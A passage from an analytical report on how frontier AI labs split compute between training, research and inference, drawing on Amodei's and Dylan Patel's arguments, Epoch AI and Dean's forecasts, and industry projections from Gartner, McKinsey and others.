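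### Amodei's equilibrium

GATE leaves out competition, prices and profits, which are central to how Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained the split in February 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described a "toy model" of a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute, half for training and half for serving. Serving brings in $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion.

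In this model, a lab covers its compute bill whenever its gross margin is higher than its training share. Amodei's example meets this condition, with a margin of 67% and a training share of 50%. OpenAI did not meet it in 2025, when its adjusted margin was 33% and its training share was at least 49%.

Amodei then argued that a lab doesn't fully control its split. It has to order compute before it knows how much customers will want, and research gets whatever they leave. The table extends his example to years when demand is lower or higher than the lab expected, in billions of dollars:

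| Demand | Serving | Training | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 30 | 70 | 90 | −10 |
| As expected | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Higher | 70 | 30 | 210 | 110 |

A lab may have a high training share because its sales were disappointing, or a high profit because it bought too little compute. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have bought extra capacity instead of visibly cutting research compute.

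Amodei's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why a lab that expected rapid progress wouldn't spend much more than half its compute budget on training. Amodei replied that returns to training are logarithmic, meaning that each equal improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Raising training's share from 50% to 70% would provide only 1.4 times as much training compute, and the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving models or hiring engineers. He expected labs to settle on a substantial fraction, "not 5%, not 95%", and said 50% was not exactly Anthropic's target.

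Diminishing returns alone don't lead to a split near 50%. Suppose revenue is proportional to inference compute multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of training compute to the minimum needed for a sellable model. If that minimum is a thousandth of the lab's training compute, the lab earns the most by putting about 13% of its compute into training. It should put in half only if the minimum is a little over a third of its training compute. The minimum could be that high when rivals are close behind, so the case for a high training share depends heavily on competition.

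Amodei argued that a lab that only trained models would have no revenue to buy more compute, while one that only served customers would fall behind its competitors and lose its customers. He expected three or four companies to survive because entering the market is so expensive, and compared the result to a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each choose how much to produce and all keep some profit.

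Amodei also used hypothetical numbers to illustrate his argument that labs lose money because they are paying for bigger successors to their current models. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year, it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, while the lab spends $10 billion training its successor. Training makes up 91% of compute spending that year, even though it is only half of what the lab spends on the first model over its life. Amodei expected this pattern to end because compute, which was tripling each year, can't outgrow the economy forever. Dwarkesh Patel objected that a lab's margins depend on having one of the best models, so it might never be able to stop improving them.

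### Patel's case for more training

Dylan Patel expects training's share of compute to rise. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that labs would give "less and less compute to inference over time", though he acknowledged that most people expect the opposite. A megawatt of compute costs roughly $10–15 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue had been as high as $50 million per megawatt. A lab could therefore spend $10 on serving, earn $50, and put the whole profit into training.

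If a lab has no outside money and no other costs, the largest training share it can afford equals its gross margin. With $50 of revenue for each $10 spent on serving, that share is 80%. Amodei and Patel both use this arithmetic, but Amodei expects labs to stop below the limit and keep some profit, while Patel expects them to spend close to the limit because they believe better AI will be worth far more later.

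Anthropic's accounts fit Patel's numbers reasonably well. If 40% of its compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 went to serving, each dollar spent on serving brought in about $4.40 of revenue. At $50 million of revenue per megawatt, that implies a cost of about $11 million per megawatt, within Patel's range.

His evidence that the shift has already begun is weaker. Anthropic kept adding compute while its revenue growth slowed, and he concluded that more of the new capacity must be going to research. But Anthropic also cut its prices in the third quarter, so it could have been serving many more requests without earning much more.

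Investors might also object. Dwarkesh Patel imagined a lab with 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 that raised its training share from 60% to 70%. At $100 billion of revenue per gigawatt, the lab would give up $200 billion a year. Dylan Patel thought that executives and boards would still choose to build more advanced AI. They may find that choice harder to defend once their companies are public and shareholders can compare the lost revenue with the results.

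The price of compute could also limit the shift. Patel thought labs might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get most of the world's supply. If a megawatt cost $40 million and brought in $80 million in revenue, a lab could fund a training share of at most 50% from sales.

### If rivals catch up too quickly

Both arguments depend on customers paying much more for a leading model than it costs to run. Sevilla and colleagues found that GPT-5 didn't stay ahead long enough to pay for itself. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, and made about $2 billion of gross profit in the four months before a successor replaced it. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three.

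Sevilla and colleagues compare models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. Their calculation is evidence against the claim that each model already earns back its development costs. They don't conclude that training is a bad investment, since some of the research behind GPT-5 will also improve later models.

Labs also face a threat from rivals that spend less on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, yet such labs can stay fairly close by using their compute more efficiently. Dylan Patel made a similar point about leading Chinese labs, most of which have no more than 200 megawatts. He also said that anyone can rent chips, download an open model such as Kimi, and sell access to it for more than the chips cost to rent.

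So far the leading labs earn several times more from the same compute, which suggests customers still value the difference. Patel warned that this could change if safety concerns or regulation stopped labs from releasing their best models, because open models would then compete with weaker products.

A close race between well-funded labs makes each of them replace its models sooner, which raises the training share for as long as investors will cover the losses. Competition from cheap substitutes lowers the share by reducing what a lab can charge. If substitutes forced gross margins down to 30%, a lab funded only by its own revenue could spend no more than 30% of its compute budget on training.

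## Forecasts of computing power and of its uses

Forecasts in dollars assume that labs can buy as much computing as they want. Projections in chips and FLOP test that assumption. They suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which can't continue much beyond 2030.

### Extrapolating to 2030

In September 2025, Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind. The compute used to train notable AI models had grown by a factor of 4–5 each year since 2010. Epoch AI projected that this growth would continue and that the largest models of 2030 would take about 10^29 FLOP to train, 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025.

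Epoch AI extended the trend and then looked for anything that might break it. It notes that extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of 2024's largest training run fairly accurately. It considered investment, training data, electric power, chip production and delays in moving data between chips, and found that none would clearly stop the trend before 2030. Investment was the most uncertain. The cost of training had been growing two- to threefold a year, and if that continued, the chips and data centres for a leading 2030 model would cost about $200 billion.

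Fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 1,024 in five years, so it is consistent with a figure of 10^29 FLOP in 2030 only if the leading models of 2025 took about 10^26 FLOP. But the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. Reaching 10^29 from that level in five years would require growth of only 2.9 times a year.

Epoch AI expected the labs' inference compute to grow 4–5x a year as well. It based this partly on reports that 60–80% of large AI developers' spending and energy use had gone to inference. That share is higher than in its later estimates for OpenAI, which put inference at 26% of compute in 2024 and about half in 2025. The energy reports may cover whole companies, including products that have little to do with frontier models.

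There were several reasons to think inference wouldn't slow training down. Reasoning models made inference compute more useful, but they also improve with more training. A lab pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Under Erdil's trade-off, it is best to have training and inference budgets of similar size. Epoch AI also noted that the world's installed AI compute and the largest training clusters had both grown about 2.3 times a year, which suggests that neither use was crowding out the other.

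Epoch AI described two ways this could change. A large training run might need more power in a few places than the grid can supply. Labs would then have chips they could use for inference, which can run almost anywhere, but not for a large run. Investors might also lose faith in bigger models, in which case labs would cut training and make their money from models close to the existing ones. Epoch AI saw no sign that either would happen by 2030.

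Training compute can't grow four- to fivefold a year indefinitely while total installed capacity grows 2.3-fold. According to Epoch AI, a single frontier run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was running, so training compute had room to grow faster than the total. But if runs stay the same length, five years at these rates would raise that share to 40% with fourfold growth and to 121% with fivefold growth. Fivefold growth therefore can't last five years unless chip production speeds up or runs get longer.

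Epoch AI has found that training runs lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year from 2020. It also found that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a lab would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. If that trend continues, the largest runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

### The labs' share of the world's chips

A lab's total compute has less room to grow than the compute for a single training run, because labs already use a large part of the world's AI compute. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of those were in operation. The paper concludes that the five best-supplied labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs)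 probably used less than half of the chips in operation.

Epoch AI's September estimates support this, since the labs' total of 6.1 million H100-equivalents is 38% of 16 million. But if installation takes six months, only about 12 million were in operation, and the labs used 51% of those. The remaining chips probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend posts or generate video.

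OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute. OpenAI had quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. You used these rates in what he called a "naïve illustration". The table works it through from 16 million H100-equivalents, with all quantities in millions:

| Years from the start | World | Two labs | Labs' share |
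|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 3.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 48 | 13 | 27% |
| 2 | 144 | 51 | 36% |
| 3 | 432 | 205 | 47% |
| 4 | 1,296 | 819 | 63% |
| 5 | 3,888 | 3,277 | 84% |

The labs' share grows by a third each year, because 4 ÷ 3 is about 1.33. At that rate, it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five years. After about five years and seven months, the two labs would need every AI chip in the world.

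The world's total is unlikely to keep tripling for that long. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected AI data centres to need about 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027. Even at half that, the 3.9 billion H100-equivalents in the last row would draw about 1.1 terawatts, not far below the 1.35 terawatts that Dean projected for the whole US power system. More recent data also suggest slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate and the two labs kept quadrupling theirs, they would need all of it by the middle of 2029.

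Once the labs use nearly all the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling each year, chip production would have to quadruple each year too. AI chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending on them would have to triple annually. You's starting point was perhaps $1 trillion of spending on chips and data centres in 2027. Tripling that each year gives about $27 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of the world's current output. Such growth would be feasible, in You's view, only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

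This wouldn't stop AI progress. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving. But how each lab divides its computing budget would matter more. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, split evenly between research and serving users. If its compute quadruples, it can double research to 100 units and still have 300 for serving. If its compute grows by only 30%, doubling research leaves 30 units for serving, down from 50.

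OpenAI already expected its power capacity to grow a little more slowly. Its internal forecast for 2027 was "low double-digit" gigawatts (reported by You). If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with 3-fold a year before.

### What slower growth would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay AI abilities. It measured ability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. At 50% reliability, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

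In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the model reduces to

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant and both rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of research compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

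Whitfill and colleagues estimated c from OpenAI's record and applied it to the compute forecast that The Information reported in 2025. In that forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown.

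Whitfill and colleagues also checked whether time horizon rises steadily with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted both families well, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They did not consider this evidence decisive.

OpenAI's February 2026 forecast implies an even sharper slowdown, with research spending rising about 2% in 2029 and falling by about a fifth in 2030. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, research compute grows by about a third in 2029 and by only 3% in 2030. OpenAI's compute and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1. Time horizons would therefore also grow by about a third in 2029 and hardly at all in 2030, after more than tripling each year. Anyone at OpenAI who believed this model would have a strong reason to raise the forecast for research spending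 in those years.

Raising the training share would help only briefly. If a lab went from spending half of its compute on research to spending all of it, its research compute would double once, which in this model is equivalent to about seven months of progress at the old rate.

The model's most debatable assumption is that only compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI ever faster without more chips. In an appendix, they add researchers' labour as a second input. If labour slows along with compute, the result stays the same, but a rapidly growing workforce of AI agents would shorten the delays.

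### Shares for each use

Dean's *Compute Forecast* is one of the few forecasts to divide a lab's compute in detail. It appeared in April 2025 with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Dean modelled a leading lab on OpenAI and gave these shares of its compute:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
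| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Outside users | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| First four rows together | 65% | 68% | 70% | 77% | 83% |

Monitoring means using cheaper models to check what other models are doing. The last row shows the training share as this report defines it. That share rises throughout, even though the share for training runs halves. The same forecast could therefore support both a headline that training is shrinking and one that research is taking over.

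In the scenario, training runs lose share because the lab keeps their compute roughly constant in 2027 and uses new chips for experiments. Outside users lose share because the lab delays releasing its best models, which are more valuable to its own researchers. Compute for outside users still grows more than 20-fold between 2024 and late 2027 because the lab's total grows 60-fold.

Dean calls these shares "a best guess not an informed forecast", and even the 2024 figures are rough. The evidence for 40% on training runs was that it would be consistent with one large pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and two and a half months of reinforcement learning on the same number. Those jobs account for only about 22% of the chip time in Dean's 2024 total, so either there were other large runs or 40% is too high. The 33% for outside users is better grounded because it starts from Sam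 Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day and adjusts for growth in use.

Dean's forecasts of total compute have been fairly accurate. Dean forecast that the leading lab would use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during that year, an average of about 900,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate. Dean's forecasts of how labs would divide their compute were less accurate. Dean expected 30% to go to serving outside users in 2025, but OpenAI seems to have used about half of its compute for this.

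The 2027 columns depend on the scenario, in which AI becomes a better programmer than any human early in the year and a better researcher a few months later. If AI reaches these milestones later, the shift towards experiments should also come later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later publication from the group behind AI 2027, mainly forecasts when AI will reach such milestones, not how a lab will divide its budget.

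In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed the compute thresholds that governments use to decide which models to regulate. To do this, they assumed that training would take 40% of compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. In an appendix, they also considered the much higher shares in Epoch AI's GATE model, which fall from 90% to 70%.

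The choice of training share has only a modest effect on forecasts of training compute, because total compute is growing so quickly. If the total quadruples each year, cutting training's share from 40% to 30% delays any given amount of training compute by only two and a half months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of that increase comes from growth in total compute, so a moderately different training share would mainly change when models pass the threshold.

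The next table compares these shares with the figures for OpenAI. Dean's 2027 figures are averages for the year, weighted by the compute in each quarter.

| | Dean, training runs | Dean, all research | Kumar and Manning, training | Epoch AI, OpenAI's research | OpenAI's February 2026 forecast, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 65% | – | 74% | – |
| 2025 | 40% | 68% | 40% | about 50% | – |
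| 2026 | 40% | 70% | 40% | – | 69% |
| 2027 | 24% | 79% | 30% | – | 69–76% |
| 2028 | – | – | 30% | – | 71–73% |
| 2030 | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Basis | Rough estimate for 2024, then guesses | Rough estimate for 2024, then guesses | Assumed | Estimated from press reports | Reconstructed from press reports |

The 2028 figure in the last column also covers 2029. Kumar and Manning's shares are close to Dean's for training runs alone, and well below every figure for all research. They may be reasonable forecasts for training runs, but they would be far too low as forecasts of the share of its computing budget that a lab spends on developing models.

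Dean's 70% for 2026 is close to OpenAI's forecast of 69%, made ten months later. After 2027, Dean expects research to take a growing share because AI makes research more productive, whereas OpenAI told investors that research spending would level off and spending on serving would catch up. OpenAI's forecast for 2030 therefore doesn't seem to allow for AI research agents that need far more compute.

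### AI agents as a research cost

The cost of a lab's researchers has mostly been their salaries. When AI agents do some of the researchers' work, the lab pays for the agents' inference, which counts as research compute.

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. Epoch AI found in October that this spending on inference was doubling roughly every month.

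Researchers' use of agents was probably still a small part of OpenAI's compute in August. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who used an average of $2,000 a day at the prices customers pay, the total would be about $1.5 billion a year. With a gross margin of 52–67%, the computing would cost OpenAI $0.5–0.7 billion, or 1–1.4% of the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026. Dean's guess for that year was 4%. Four more monthly doublings would raise the share to between 15% and 22%, so either the growth slows soon or agents become one of the lab's largest uses of compute.

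Dean expected it to slow. In the scenario, the share of compute for AI researchers stops rising at 6%, even when they are better than humans, because more of them would only produce ideas that the lab lacks the compute to test. The share for experiments rises to 35%, so AI researchers affect the budget mainly by increasing the need for experiments.

How far this goes depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Takeoff models, which simulate AI speeding up its own development, often have separate inputs for the compute that runs experiments and the compute that runs automated researchers. The version with labour in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix can show what is at stake. It makes research output proportional to

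E^(1−α) × L^α

where E is compute for experiments, L is labour, and α measures how much labour matters. If agents supplied all the labour and ran on the same chips, the best plan would give them a fraction α of the compute that goes to agents and experiments together. Dean's 6% and 35% imply an α of about 0.15. If α were 0.5, agents and experiments would get about 20% of the lab's compute each.

Dean's table ends in 2027, so any figure for 2030 is an extrapolation. OpenAI's February forecast implies about $190 billion of compute spending in 2030. AI researchers would account for $11 billion of that at Dean's 6%, or about $39 billion at 20%. Even the lower figure exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI spent on all research compute in 2025.

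Some evidence suggests that labs find other research uses for computing power when their plans change. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute freed by new safety controls tends to move to other research. One week at one lab is a small sample, but it suggests that restricting a particular model wouldn't automatically leave more compute for customers.

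If agents do come to use a large share of a lab's compute, the share used for inference will be an even less useful guide to how much goes to the lab's users. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, synthetic data, AI researchers, outside users and monitoring are all mostly inference, and together they take 45% of the compute. Reinforcement learning and other post-training take another 19%, much of which is also inference. Inference could therefore take up to 64% of the lab's compute, while outside users get 13%.

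## Industry forecasts in which inference takes most AI computing

Research firms, consultancies and chipmakers mostly expect inference to take between 55% and two thirds of AI computing at some point between 2026 and 2030. These forecasts cover a whole industry or market, of which the labs are only part, so they don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's forecast, in which training takes around 70% of compute through 2029 and still about half in 2030.

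### The forecasts and what they count

The research firm Gartner forecasts spending on AI chips and related equipment rented from cloud companies. Gartner (2025) forecast that inference would account for 55% of this spending in 2026 and more than 65% in 2029. Ten months later, Gartner (2026) raised its estimate of the 2026 market from $37.5 billion to $42.3 billion, kept the inference share at 55%, and forecast a 59% share for 2027. Gartner may be applying an assumed share to the total, since the share stayed the same when the total changed, but its full analysis is available only to clients. In the updated forecast, spending on training also grows, from $19 billion in 2026 to about $27 billion in 2027.

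OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is more than Gartner's total for the worldwide market, so that total must leave out much of what the labs buy.

Deloitte has the highest forecast for 2026, expecting inference to take about two thirds of all AI computing, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Its source is the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an article by Rodrigo Liang. Liang is chief executive of SambaNova, which Deloitte lists among the companies that make chips optimised for inference. He wrote of an "emerging consensus" that inference would roughly equal training in 2025 and exceed it in 2026. He offered no data and no figure for 2026, so the two thirds seems to be Deloitte's own extrapolation.

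The most detailed forecast is in McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*. It comes from the firm's own model of data centre demand and is in gigawatts of power:

| | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inference | 20.9 | 93.3 | 35% |
| AI training | 23.1 | 62.2 | 22% |
| Other computing | 38.3 | 63.5 | 11% |
| Inference as share of AI | 48% | 60% | – |

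The power used for training is forecast to grow 2.7-fold even as its share falls. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* puts inference at "more than 40 percent" of data centre demand in 2030. That demand includes non-AI computing, so training does not account for all of the rest.

McKinsey warns that growth could slow to 4–7% a year if chips and models become more efficient and permits and power for data centres are hard to get. Inference would then need only 25–29 gigawatts in 2030, or about 30% of the AI total if training still reached 62 gigawatts. A power shortage would presumably slow training too, so inference's share is unlikely to fall that far, but it could well stay below half.

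The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, from the property firm JLL, says that inference could overtake training a little later, in 2027. JLL estimates that AI made up about a quarter of data centre workloads in 2025, whereas AI accounts for 53% of the power in McKinsey's figures for that year. Workloads and power are different measures, but a gap this large suggests that nobody has a firm baseline for the industry.

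The chipmaker AMD (2026) showed slides in which inference rises from 40% to 60% of the total. According to Digital Citizen's *AMD Says It Now Holds 46% of Data Centre CPU Revenue*, AMD presented inference as already the larger part of AI workloads. AMD expects the market for AI chips in data centres to grow from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030. If training took 40% of the 2030 market, it would come to $560 billion, nearly three times the whole market in 2025.

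| Source | Year | Inference share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 2026 | about 67% | "All compute" |
| Gartner | 2026 | 55% | Spending on rented AI infrastructure |
| Gartner | 2027 | 59% | Spending on rented AI infrastructure |
| JLL | 2027 | could pass 50% | Data centre workloads |
| Gartner | 2029 | more than 65% | Spending on rented AI infrastructure |
| McKinsey | 2030 | 60% | Electric power |

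All these firms stand to gain from the growth they predict. AMD sells the chips, JLL works in data centre property, and the other three sell advice to companies deciding how much to invest. Chipmakers have a particular reason to emphasise inference. As McKinsey notes, inference costs are tied directly to revenue, while training is often hard to link to a commercial result, so a forecast of growing inference makes continued chip purchases easier to justify. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called inference "the driver of AI going forward" while raising the company's market forecast, according to Fierce Sensors' *AMD's Su sees inference, agentic AI driving grand TAM for AI*. Nvidia markets its current system as "the king of inference".

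The forecasts may still be right, but for these reasons their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, especially since at least one of them rests on a chip executive's impression of what others believed.

### How agents could make inference dominant

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which doesn't sell chips or advice to data centre investors, also expects inference to matter more. Its report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) concludes that the balance of AI's energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". This is a judgement about the direction of the industry. The IEA's model of electricity demand starts from server shipments, which can't by themselves show the split between training and inference because a server can do either.

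Ordinary chat could not account for such a shift. Spencer and Singh consider 10 billion text queries a day, about the number of internet searches made worldwide. Even at a generous 1 watt-hour each, these queries would use roughly 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres used in 2025.

Agents could account for it. Spencer and Singh estimate that an agent that reasons its way through several steps may use about 50 watt-hours of chip electricity on a single task. At the same 10 billion a day, that comes to

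10 billion × 50 watt-hours × 365 ≈ 183 terawatt-hours a year

which is more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. For comparison, ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, and OpenAI put the average at 0.34 watt-hours. The number of tasks would therefore not have to grow much for inference to become enormous, if most of them became agentic.

The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, so the 50 watt-hour figure will soon be out of date. Spencer and Singh still expect total consumption to rise, because cheaper AI attracts more use and people move on to more demanding tasks.

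They also point out that the companies that publish their energy use per query haven't said how they will divide their planned capacity between training, agents, video and other uses. The IEA therefore has no more access to the labs' plans than other outsiders do.

### Demand for tokens and the supply of inference

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was probably growing about three times as fast as the world's chip capacity to supply them.

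On the supply side, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model. About 3.4 million of these chips existed at the end of 2025, and they had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that the time to answer a batch of requests depended on whichever took longer, doing the arithmetic or moving data in and out of memory. It then adjusted its calculation to match 111 measured runs of a nearly identical version of Kimi, which lowered the estimate for short requests from 36 billion output tokens a second to 20 billion.

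Output depends heavily on how much text the model has to process first. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is realistic for a long programming session. Epoch AI expects supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year in either case.

Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI started from heavy AI use at two companies. Meta's employees were generating about 1 million output tokens each per day, and some Apple engineers reportedly had an allowance of $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million tokens from Kimi. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI took the growth rate of about tenfold a year from the total tokens that Google and the industry as a whole have been processing.

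If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 each year. The table shows how long it would take to catch up from each of Epoch AI's starting points:

| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Supply per second | If demand starts at 4 billion | If demand starts at 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 5 months | 3.2 years |
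| 128,000 | 500 million | already short | 10 months |

A shortage could therefore have begun already or be more than four years away. Epoch AI thinks it is near, particularly for agents with long inputs, and mentions that Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. However, capacity may be growing faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its *AI scaling* lists 4.6-fold annual growth in agentic inference capacity for November 2026, which would lengthen the 3.2 years in the middle row to 4.4.

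Epoch AI calls its demand figures imperfect. It doesn't know how large the models that generate today's tokens are, and a token from a small model takes much less computing than one from Kimi. Changes in price have also affected demand. The supply figures are too low in one respect, because they leave out 60% of the world's computing power, and too high in another, because they assume that the remaining chips do no training.

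Even a severe shortage wouldn't determine how labs divide their compute. It would raise the price of tokens from the best models, giving labs a reason to move chips from research to serving. But it would also raise a lab's revenue per chip, so the lab could afford more training. Epoch AI expects part of the adjustment to come from everyday users moving to smaller models and companies working harder on efficiency.

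### From an industry share to a lab's share

The industry's inference share is an average of what labs do and what everyone else does, weighted by how much compute each has. The following example uses invented numbers:

| | Part of all compute | Used for inference | Contribution to industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Everyone else | 60% | 90% | 54 points |
| Industry | 100% | 74% | 74 points |

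Labs spend half of their compute on training, but reading the 74% as a forecast for labs would put that share at only about a quarter.

The rest of the industry probably devotes a larger share of its computing to inference than the labs do. Gartner's examples of inference include recommendation engines and fraud detection, which run continuously and may have no connection to a frontier model. Many companies also run models that they didn't train. Liang describes businesses that download an open model such as Meta's Llama, adjust it with their own data and run it, skipping the expensive part of training. When a cloud company rents chips to such a business, the computing counts toward the industry total but not toward any lab's budget. Epoch AI likewise leaves out capacity that a lab's parent company rents to others.

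The 90% in the example is a guess, though, and the result is sensitive to it. Suppose that McKinsey is right about 60% for the industry in 2030 and that labs have 40% of the compute. The labs' own inference share could then be almost anything:

| Everyone else's inference share | Labs' inference share |
|---|---|
| 90% | 15% |
| 75% | 38% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis holds both views at once. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he predicts that inference will be a market "much bigger than oil", yet he also expects labs to devote a shrinking part of their compute to it. The two are compatible if the market grows fast enough, or if much of the inference happens outside the labs. (Patel has an interest of his own here, as chip and cloud companies have donated more than $50 million of hardware for his firm's inference tests.)

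### Whether the forecasts conflict with OpenAI's

OpenAI's February 2026 forecast implies that inference for users will take about 48% of its compute in 2030. If every lab divided its compute that way, inference could still take 60% of all AI compute, as McKinsey forecasts, provided that the labs had no more than about 77% of the total. If they had more, inference's share would fall below 60% even if the rest of the industry used all its compute for inference.

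The limit is tighter in 2029, when OpenAI expects training to take about 72% of its compute spending. If the industry moves smoothly toward McKinsey's 2030 figures, inference would use 58% of its AI power in 2029, and the labs could have at most 59% of the compute for the forecasts to be consistent. Their share was lower in 2025, probably under half, but at the growth rates in You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would pass 59% during 2029. The forecasts could not all be right after that, although a gap of a few points would mean little because McKinsey measures power and OpenAI measures money.

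For now, the industry forecasts and the investor documents don't contradict each other, because they cover different totals. The industry forecasts are evidence that demand for inference will grow quickly, and some of that demand will reach the labs. They don't show how much of a lab's budget inference will take.

The forecasts that do concern labs are OpenAI's own, Dean's shares for a leading lab, and Patel's expectation that training's share will grow. All three put research at no less than half of a lab's compute in every year they cover. Only OpenAI's can be used to estimate the split in 2030.

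## What the projections imply for the size of training runs

A lab spends only part of its research budget on final training runs, and it divides that part among several models. How much arithmetic each model gets then depends on the price of chips and on how well the lab uses them:

size of one run = research budget × final-run share × FLOP per dollar ÷ number of runs

The FLOP per dollar come from turning round the formula that Denain and Wu use for costs:

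FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour

Outsiders know chip prices and speeds fairly well, but much less about the share of compute that goes to final training runs, which Epoch AI has estimated for only three companies.

### How much goes to final runs

Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. Epoch AI calculated this figure by adding up the cost of the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. This period starts a quarter later than the spending period because a lab pays for a run some months before it releases or announces the model.

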